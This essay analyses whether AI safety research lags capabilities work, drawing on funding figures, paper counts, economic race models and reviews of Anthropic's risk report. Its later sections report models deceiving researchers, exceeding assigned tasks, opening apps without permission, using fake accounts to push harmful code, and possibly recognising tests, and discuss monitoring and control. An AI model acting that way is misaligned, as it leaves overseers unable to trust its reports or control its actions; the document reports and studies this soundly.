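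Adding up such announcements more carefully wouldn't make the total much more reliable. A foundation may announce a grant in one year and pay it over three. A government institute may fund a university group that also appears on a list of charities, so the same money could be counted twice. Part of the British budget pays for testing companies' models and advising ministers, which only some definitions of safety research include.

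The larger omission is companies' own spending on safety. By the rough calculation above, the compute Anthropic used for safety research in a single quarter of 2026 may have cost as much as all outside funders gave the field in a year. A total of only grants and public budgets therefore probably leaves out the largest part of the money. The total is still useful for estimating how much research happens independently of the companies.

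Capabilities spending is better documented, at least for single companies. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, based on press reports of the company's own projections from late 2025. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to another Epoch AI analysis.

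The share of compute spending that goes to research changes quickly. Estimates that Gan collects put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A ratio based on the previous year's split can therefore be out of date.

### People

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one of the few recent headcounts, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety. Roughly 600 did technical research, and the rest did policy and other non-technical work. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was about 400 in total.

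The headcount comes from listing the organisations that work on safety and estimating how many people each employs. This can easily miss people who do safety research elsewhere, and the conference papers suggest that there are now many of them. More than 800 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 had no visible link to a listed group or funder. If each of those papers had only two or three authors who wrote none of the others, these authors would already outnumber the people in the headcount. Most of them presumably work on other things too, so the number of full-time equivalents, which nobody seems to have calculated, might be much smaller.

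Calculating a ratio also requires the number of capabilities researchers, and no count of them uses the same rules. A count could include everyone who publishes on machine learning, or only the research staff of the frontier labs. The first group is many times larger than the second and includes people who use machine learning to study proteins or forecast the weather.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of effort, because people no longer do all the research. OpenAI reports that it now has an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A hundred researchers with many such assistants may get more done than several hundred without them. Safety researchers can use the same assistants, but how much help they get depends on how much compute they have.

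### The same budget against three denominators

Suppose outside funders spend $200 million a year on safety research, a round number in line with the guess above. The table compares this with three amounts that people might reasonably mean by "spending on AI".

| Compared with | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | about $400 billion | 1 to 2,000 |
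| Research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | about $12 billion | 1 to 60 |
| Pay of 4,000 capabilities researchers at $500,000 each | $2 billion | 1 to 10 |

The first amount is what the four companies reported, most of it for data centres. The second combines the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training models with half of OpenAI's compute spending, which was about $17 billion. The third is made up, because the companies don't publish what they pay their capabilities researchers. Doubling the salaries would change the ratio to 1 to 20.

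The ratios differ by a factor of two hundred, although the safety budget is the same in each row. The second row is probably the fairest, since it at least compares research with research, while the first mostly compares research with buildings and chips. Companies will use those chips for years, and much of the work will be serving customers, running advertising systems and renting out computing power. Epoch AI found that frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Only part of that compute goes to research.

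The ratios also depend on the estimate of safety spending. If Anthropic's 6% had already applied in 2025, the company's safety research would have used about $250 million of compute, more than the entire assumed safety budget. Moving that sum from capabilities to safety changes the second ratio from 1:60 to about 1:27, and including OpenAI's safety research would change it further.

Claims that capabilities research gets ten thousand times as much money as safety research usually depend on the broadest definition of capabilities spending and the narrowest definition of safety spending. Even then the ratio is doubtful, because one ten-thousandth of $400 billion is $40 million, which is less than the British institute alone receives.

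There is also no reason to expect the two sides to be roughly equal, although such ratios imply that they should be. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, while a safety researcher can often run experiments on a model that somebody else has already paid to train. A lab that did everything its safety researchers asked for might still spend several times as much on capabilities. A ratio of total spending would also improve if the companies cancelled half their data centres, even if nobody learned anything new about making AI safe.

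### Three meanings of "lag"

People who say that safety research lags behind capabilities research may mean that it gets a smaller share of the effort, that it grows more slowly, or that it falls short of what is needed. The evidence for these three claims is very uneven.

The figures clearly show that safety makes up a small minority of papers, and of research compute at the only lab where anyone has measured it. The errors would have to be enormous to change this. If Anthropic had missed half of its safety work, the true share would still be only 12%. The size of the gap in money and people is much less certain, though it is hard to construct a plausible comparison in which safety has more of either.

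Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew more than a hundredfold, while the number of other papers roughly quadrupled. The gap still widened by thousands of papers because safety started from almost nothing. McAleese's headcounts also suggest that the safety field has grown fast.

The compute data cover only one week, so they can't show a trend. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If safety's share stayed the same, compute for safety research also quadrupled, and so did compute for capabilities research, which has far more.

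The picture changes if growth is measured by what researchers achieve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic had invited it to examine internal data and interview staff. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the researchers believed help from AI explained much of the acceleration. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

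There is no matching estimate for safety, and no one has shown whether researchers now make models safer twice as fast as they did a year ago. Safety research may be catching up in the number of papers while falling behind in results, but the data don't establish this.

The claim about need is the most important of the three, and the counts provide little evidence for or against it. It concerns whether AI systems are becoming more powerful than people can keep safe, which is the danger in Joe Carlsmith's model. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is several times Anthropic's share, though their category is broader. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow its work on capabilities so that safety measures could catch up. Amodei knows more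 than most people about the state of the research, so his statement deserves weight, but it is a judgement and includes no measurement of the shortfall.

Gan's model gives an idea of what a proper estimate would involve. It starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a lab develops AI at full speed and humans have a 75% chance of permanently losing control. Gan assumes the lab gives 5% of its compute to safety. Raising this to nearly 15%, by taking compute from customers, lowers the risk to about 58%. Concentrating the extra safety work early lowers it to about 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. If the initial risk is 25%, the same early effort lowers it to about 14%.

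Gan is clear that these numbers only follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. One especially important assumption is that half of what a lab learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, while the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Nobody has measured the real returns. That would require estimating how much a particular piece of safety work reduces the danger, which is much harder than counting the papers it produces.

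## Why would an AI company spend too little on safety research?

The usual economic explanation is that a company weighs the cost of research against its own gain, and most of the gain from safety research goes to others. Rivals can use the findings without paying for them, and outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a serious accident. Competition makes the problem worse if a careful company risks losing its lead. A company can therefore spend too little even if everyone there is careful and sincere.

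### Research that anyone can copy

The economist Richard Nelson pointed out in 1959 that basic research seldom produces anything to sell. It makes later inventions possible, often many of them and in fields nobody predicted, so the company that paid for the research may not be the one that profits.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) generalized the argument. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. A buyer can't judge what it is worth without learning it, and then no longer needs to pay for it. The first buyer can also pass on copies for almost nothing, and employees take what they know to their next job. Patents help only a little. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a certain metal resists heat. It might charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, but it can hardly charge an inventor who hears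 of the discovery and starts testing related metals.

Research is also risky, and companies can't insure against failure without weakening their incentive to succeed. Arrow concluded that private companies would do too little research of every kind, especially basic research, so governments or other bodies that don't depend on profit would have to pay for some of it. Nelson later reviewed the 1959 argument in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* and stood by most of it, but conceded that companies had patented some basic findings. Companies also do research partly to understand others' discoveries, which makes the problem somewhat milder.

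Safety research gets less funding than capabilities research because it is harder to make money from. A lab can keep a better training method secret and earn money from the model it produces, but it can't charge anyone for preventing a disaster. Copying alone can't explain the gap. If one lab published a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, every other lab could adopt it, but the same is true of many discoveries that make models more capable.

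Labs also have less reason to keep safety findings secret. A disaster caused by one lab could ruin the whole industry, so each lab has a selfish reason to give its safety methods to rivals. Sharing puts existing findings to use, but it also gives each lab a reason to wait for another to pay for the next one.

### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than those who made the decision that caused it. Pollution is the textbook example, and an accident with a powerful AI system could be a much larger one.

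Suppose a safety project costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a certain accident from 1% to 0.8%. The accident would do $100 billion of damage, so the reduction is worth $200 million to society, four times the project's cost. But only $10 billion of the damage would fall on the company, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. The company's expected saving is $20 million, so it would lose $30 million on the project and turn it down. If three rivals could use the results equally well, the project would be worth $800 million to society. It would still be worth only $20 million to the company that pays for it, unless a rival's accident would hurt that company too.

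Suppose the project also makes the product more reliable, and customers pay enough for this to add $40 million to profits instead of nothing. The company now gains $60 million from spending $50 million, so it goes ahead. Society gets the protection against accidents as a by-product.

But commercial value can also change what gets studied. If the engineers could achieve the same gain in reliability for $25 million by leaving out the work on the rare accident, the company would make $15 million from the cheaper version and only $10 million from the full one. It would choose the cheaper version, and could honestly describe it as work on reliability.

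### A race in which caution costs speed

A company also has rivals to consider. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

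After that, only the winner's safety level matters. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", e. At an enmity of 1, a team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it wouldn't care who won.

Suppose *n* teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. If all of them choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team also adds ε to the chance of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds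 1, the teams choose full safety. In either case, no team gains by changing its choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It also falls when μ is smaller, because cutting corners then affects the result more than skill does.

Knowledge changes the calculation. When teams know their own capability but not their rivals', the weak ones gamble. When everyone knows everything, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

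| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, more teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. When μ is 10, the chance of disaster falls from about 1.3% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

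The model explains carelessness better than it explains small research budgets. In the model, safety means precautions that slow a team down. Teams can't discover a method that makes everyone safer or charge more for a safer product. Each team also chooses only once, so it can't respond to what the others do.

### What newer models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Arrow had found that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a competitive industry does, because its invention partly replaces profits it already earns. Competition similarly encourages more effort in the race models, but there the extra effort is harmful.

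They also identify a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI is worth less than nothing to them on average. Dziuda explains in an account by the university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every firm would ease the pressure to race, which no firm can escape alone. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because some of the extra resources go to safety.

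Researchers disagree about whether fear of disaster restrains competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that even a very large catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because the same risk appears in every player's calculation and cancels out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result by modeling two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest is enough to hold them back. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

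The disagreement seems to depend on whether one firm's restraint makes anyone safer. Two firms far ahead of everyone else can lower the risk by slowing down, and each knows it. A firm with a dozen close rivals may reasonably think its choices will barely change the risk. Neither result is directly about research budgets, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge arrives by itself, so no firm has to pay for it.

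These two also conclude that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once, and a leader who can see its margin knows how little safety it can get away with. In a longer contest, firms also need knowledge to catch a rival that breaks its word. AI companies release new models every few months, so the longer contest probably describes them better.

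In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs racing through a dangerous period of AI development and tries to measure how much each of two causes contributes to the problem. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each improves its odds of winning a commercial prize by arriving early. Left to race, the labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint value would take 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. Making the prize independent of speed achieves 91% of that reduction if it is done first, but only 39% if the labs already count all the danger they cause. Neither cause has a single correct share because the two multiply each other.

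These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The 75% again comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to put half their compute into capabilities research. The contest's large role follows almost automatically from these assumptions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives some support to the assumption that being first matters a lot, as it describes frontier companies as racing aggressively for a share of a growing market. But any estimate of how much an early lead is worth is still a guess.

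Gan finds that if each unit of safety research taught the labs a quarter more, the risk would fall only from 75% to 66%, because the labs would respond by racing faster. At an unchanged pace, it would fall to 63%.

Racing can also harm safety research without reducing its budget. Researchers often can't study a danger until a model is capable enough to pose it. *Against racing to AGI* points out that faster development leaves them less time at each level of ability before the next arrives.

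*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but some firms instead wait so that rivals make the expensive mistakes.

### How much would society want to spend?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates the right amount with the methods governments use for road safety or air pollution. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

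The baseline case assumes a one-time 1% chance, ten years from now, that AI kills everyone. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of that removable part. The baseline also gives no weight to future generations. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones doesn't know the true values, so he also ran ten million simulations with a wide range of them. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be more than $2 trillion a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

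The least certain assumption is how effective the spending would be. If it were five times less effective than in the baseline, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones's "mitigation" also covers anything that lowers the risk, so the result isn't a budget for research specifically. The model takes the development of AI as given, which excludes slowing down as a cheaper form of protection. Still, Jones makes a strong case that the right amount could be enormous even for people who care only about themselves. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

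By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent on mitigation in the model's baseline buys about three dollars' worth of safety. Society should therefore spend that dollar, but a company that received less than a third of the benefit would not. Jones concludes that the labs' actions have huge externalities and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

### Why a company might pay anyway

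A company does receive some of the benefit of its safety research. Businesses that give an AI agent access to their files want one that won't delete them or send them to strangers. Anyone the agent harms may sue. A well-known accident could drive away customers and bring in regulators, and researchers who worry about AI may refuse to work for a careless employer. Arrow himself stressed that scientists and their backers often act for reasons other than money, and the founders' stated concern for safety may sometimes influence budgets.

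To protect itself, a company worth $1 trillion should also be willing to pay up to $2 billion to lower its chance of ruin by 0.2 percentage points, even if it cares about nobody else. That is forty times the cost of the project in the earlier example. The externality argument therefore implies that a large lab will fund the safety projects that pay for themselves, but not many others whose benefits to society would exceed their cost.

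In September 2026 OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, over safety. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

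This is evidence against the simplest version of the race model, in which a company under pressure releases whatever it has. OpenAI paid for tests that could delay a launch, and then acted on a bad result. But an agent that opens apps without permission and lies about its work is not only dangerous but also a product that paying customers would have hated, so the decision may have cost OpenAI little, or even saved it money. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test of the company's caution would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only people who had never used it.

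Liability also has limits. In the earlier example, a law that raised the company's share of the damage from 10% to 30% would make the project profitable. But no court can collect more than a company owns. A disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would cost a $1 trillion company at most a tenth of that amount, and a large enough disaster might leave no courts to enforce liability. Liability therefore gives companies the weakest incentive, relative to the harm, to prevent the accidents that worry safety researchers most.

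### Which safety work should get funded?

If the theory is right, companies will pay for safety work in proportion to the share of its benefit they receive. Research that gets a model to follow instructions, admit mistakes and stay within its permissions should be well funded, because customers notice the results. Research on preventing abuse that would embarrass the company, and on monitoring deployed models for problems, should be well funded too. A company has commercial reasons to do all of this even if its managers think talk of catastrophe is silly.

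An AI company is likely to spend much less on protection that makes its product slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse requests, unless its rivals must do the same. It is also likely to spend much less on dangers that fall mainly on strangers, such as the victims of an attack planned with a model's help, unless it expects to be blamed. It is likely to fund few studies that might show a whole training method to be unsafe, because a company that has spent billions on the method has little to gain from learning that it is.

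The label "safety research" could hide a shortage of work that is only about safety. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no science of safe AI* criticizes "safety-washing", in which companies present improvements in capability as progress in safety. The theory suggests a less cynical explanation for some cases. If managers approve the safety projects that also improve the product, the company will end up with many projects that really do serve both purposes and too few that are only about safety. The Centre also notes that the drug and nuclear industries often spend more on safety than on performance. Those industries have to satisfy regulators before they can sell or operate anything, so the comparison is weak evidence of what companies would do without that requirement.

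It is harder to predict whether a company will underfund interpretability research. This research may help engineers fix faults, which a company can profit from, but rivals could easily copy any general theory it produces. Companies seem likely to neglect research on controlling systems far more capable than today's, because it improves no current product. But a lab that expects to build such a system within two years will need the answer itself, so it may start early. The theory predicts more of this work at labs that expect rapid progress and a lasting lead than at labs that expect to be overtaken. Comparing the topics their researchers study would help test this prediction.

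## Is safety research neglected, or is it hard to do?

A topic can get little research because the people who could fund it gain little from it, because nobody knows how to study it, because outsiders can't get the data, or because the work doesn't help a scientist's career. Several of these causes can apply at once, but they need different remedies, and companies are to blame for only some of them.

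### Five explanations that don't depend on profit

Safety researchers often lack a quick measure of success. A capabilities researcher can change a training method, run a standard test and keep whatever raised the score. Ruling out a rare failure takes far more evidence. To be 95% confident that a model fails disastrously on fewer than one task in a million, a tester has to run about three million tasks without a disastrous failure. That result holds only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way on both.

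Some risks also concern systems that don't exist yet. Nobody can observe how an AI much more capable than people would evade control, so researchers have to rely on theory or build a stand-in. One kind of stand-in is a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a fault, such as deceiving its users, to see which tests detect it.

Outside researchers lack access to much of what they would like to study. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and examine how it works. But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that only AI companies have: logs of conversations with users, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to adjust a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests.

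There may also be too few trained people. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a team needs biologists who understand language models, and a foundation can't produce many of those in a year.

The last explanation is that machine learning conferences reward gains in performance, which gives young researchers who need publications a reason to pursue them. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers from two of the main conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. Nearly all of them appealed to performance. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed its possible harms.

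These papers are now old, and highly cited papers were never typical. Safety papers made up about 8% of the total at two such conferences in 2026, so these conferences don't exclude safety research. They may still influence which kinds of safety research people do.

### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations, including commercial interest, predict that safety research will be a small field, so the field's size can't help us choose between them. Their predictions about its topics differ more.

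| Explanation | Topics that should be crowded | Topics that should be thin |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Faults that customers notice | Harm to strangers, and tests that could discredit a product |
| No quick measures | Attacks and defences with a success rate | Rare or slow-moving failures |
| Systems that don't exist yet | Faults in today's models | Control of far more capable models |
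| No access | Anything possible with an open-weight model | Real use, but only among outsiders |
| Too few trained people | Topics open to any machine learning researcher | Topics that need a second expertise |
| Conference rewards | New methods that beat old ones | Theory, policy and reports on a single model |

The commercial explanation applies most directly to companies, while conference rewards matter most to academics, so comparing the two groups is more informative than looking at either alone.

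### What researchers publish at conferences

The count of papers from three major conferences between 2019 and 2026 sorts its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics. The work is concentrated, with 89% of the papers in the six largest topics.

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study how models work internally | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
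| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their faults | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Build protections against harmful use | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise work they can't easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities such as hacking | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | Watch what models do as they run | 53 | 2% |
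| Multi-agent safety | Study several AI systems interacting | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | Look for models that hide their aims | 34 | 1% |
| Seven other topics | | 80 | 3% |

Companies did little of this work themselves. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Even if none of these papers overlap, they make up only about a tenth of the total. Most of the authors have no AI product to sell, so commercial interest can't directly explain what they chose to study.

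Companies may indirectly affect what academics study. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for papers from leading universities, so the companies' choices have a lot of influence. Academics may also pick topics that could get them hired by these companies.

The availability of quick measures explains well why some topics are crowded. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and a small university group can study it cheaply by recording how often an attack fools a model before and after a change. Work on red-teaming and safeguards can be scored in a similar way.

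Interpretability fits this explanation badly, because researchers have no agreed way to score whether an account of a model's inner workings is correct. Access to model parameters, which researchers need for this work, explains its growth better. Interpretability became the largest topic in 2023, when Meta released its Llama models for others to download and study. The timing is only suggestive, since ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier and also changed the field substantially.

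The conference figures make research on dangerous-capability evaluations, model organisms and control look more neglected than it is. There are twelve interpretability papers for each dangerous-capability evaluation, but companies and government institutes usually publish such tests in reports on a particular model. A conference focused on new methods has little reason to accept a report that will be out of date in six months. Research on model organisms (5 papers) and on control, meaning ways to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developers (9 papers), also appears mostly elsewhere.

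Multi-agent safety is a more useful case. AI agents that deal with other agents already exist, and a university can put several open-weight models into a simulated market and watch what they do. A lack of access or of systems to study therefore can't explain why there are only 45 papers. The lack of a standard test might explain it, and so might the topic's newness, since the count starts in 2019 and the topic hardly existed before 2024.

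### What companies publish

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. Institutions that wrote a paper together split the credit by their share of its authors, which left 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

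Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. But companies' influence came mainly from work on alignment and testing, most of it on models before release. Universities accounted for most of the influential research on bias. Only about 15–35% of the papers on testing dealt in any depth with models in everyday use, and the share was roughly the same for companies and universities.

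The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms. They found such words in 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%). They conclude that companies severely neglect harms in everyday use, and blame both commercial incentives and the view that the model itself is the source of danger.

The difference between 4% and 6% is weak evidence for that conclusion. University researchers had no product to protect, and 94% of their papers didn't cover these subjects either. The figures for individual subjects are more informative. The table shows the number of papers on each subject per thousand papers on generative AI, calculated from the study's counts.

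| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation and spam | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did, but about medicine and misinformation at well under half the universities' rate. Without the papers on accuracy, the overall shares are about 3% for companies and just over 5% for universities. The economic theory predicts roughly this pattern, because customers complain about invented facts, while misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product. But universities have medical schools and political scientists, so they might have written about medicine and misinformation at a higher rate whatever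 the companies' incentives.

Neither group published much on persuasion and related behaviour, with 6 papers from companies and 16 from universities. None covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. The companies had the conversation logs and the universities didn't, so the two groups may have published little for different reasons.

The numbers have some serious weaknesses. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety or reliability, and a different list of search words could easily change a count of six or eight. The data also end in March 2025, before most of today's agents existed. Strauss and colleagues cite press reports that Google DeepMind slowed its publications for competitive reasons. If a company has studied how persuasive its chatbot is but kept the results secret, that research isn't undone.

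In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams tried to allow for such secrecy. They sorted 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 by topic, and considered whether a company would have reason to study each topic regardless of what it had published. They identified three topics that had few or no papers and that companies were unlikely to gain stronger incentives to study: model organisms, multi-agent safety, and designing systems to be safe from the start.

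Their forecast about multi-agent safety has held up reasonably well at the conferences, where outsiders haven't filled the gap either. The case of model organisms is less clear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on the company's experience with training processes designed to go wrong, which sounds like closely related work. Research that customers wouldn't pay for may still be useful to a company that has to defend its models in public.

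### Who decides on access?

Strauss and colleagues call the companies' secrecy "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". Detailed logs might reveal bias, leaks of private data or manipulation, any of which could lead to a lawsuit. Software for recording and sharing such data already exists. If they are right, researchers often lack access because of commercial interest, so the two are not rival explanations for the lag in safety research. Users' privacy is also a good reason for caution, however.

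Events in 2026 support the view that companies can choose how much outside evaluators see. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. In October, METR published a review of one part of Anthropic's risk report after seeing only the company's internal version of the report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic chose to share extensive other private data as well.

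That access is still limited to one chosen evaluator, and thousands of university researchers have nothing like it. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's separate assessment of the company's research speed, arguing that the details could help other AI developers move faster. People worried about a race might well agree, even though the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead.

### What current methods can't establish

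Better access doesn't help if nobody knows how to answer the question. Sociologists call such research "undoable science", and some safety research seems to fit that description, at least for now.

Anthropic's August report is a good test, because the company had strong reasons to make the best possible case. The report runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In a section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop most of the remaining dangers. But if a model were misaligned in all its behaviour without anyone noticing, Anthropic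 considers it only "somewhat likely" that those barriers would prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being absent.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

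They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. The review's conclusion should worry even people who accept that the risk was low in July. If the main reason for confidence is that a model can't do much damage, capabilities research weakens that reason with every new model, and safety researchers will have to find a different one.

Safety research is hard partly because a model may recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own argument. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because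 the models recognised the test. More tests of the same kind may not settle the matter, since a model might recognise those too.

Other gaps look like ordinary work that nobody has done yet. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. The evaluators said they would need to develop more hard tasks to find one. This takes skilled people, time and money, but they know how to do it. Anthropic has a similar problem, as ai.rud.is points out, because its best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. Models score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart.

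Research on monitoring is probably feasible too. A company can plant examples of bad behaviour in its own logs and count how many its monitors catch. This test is quick, works on existing systems, and uses data the company already has. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that Anthropic's monitoring is weak, it is hard to blame that on the difficulty of the research.

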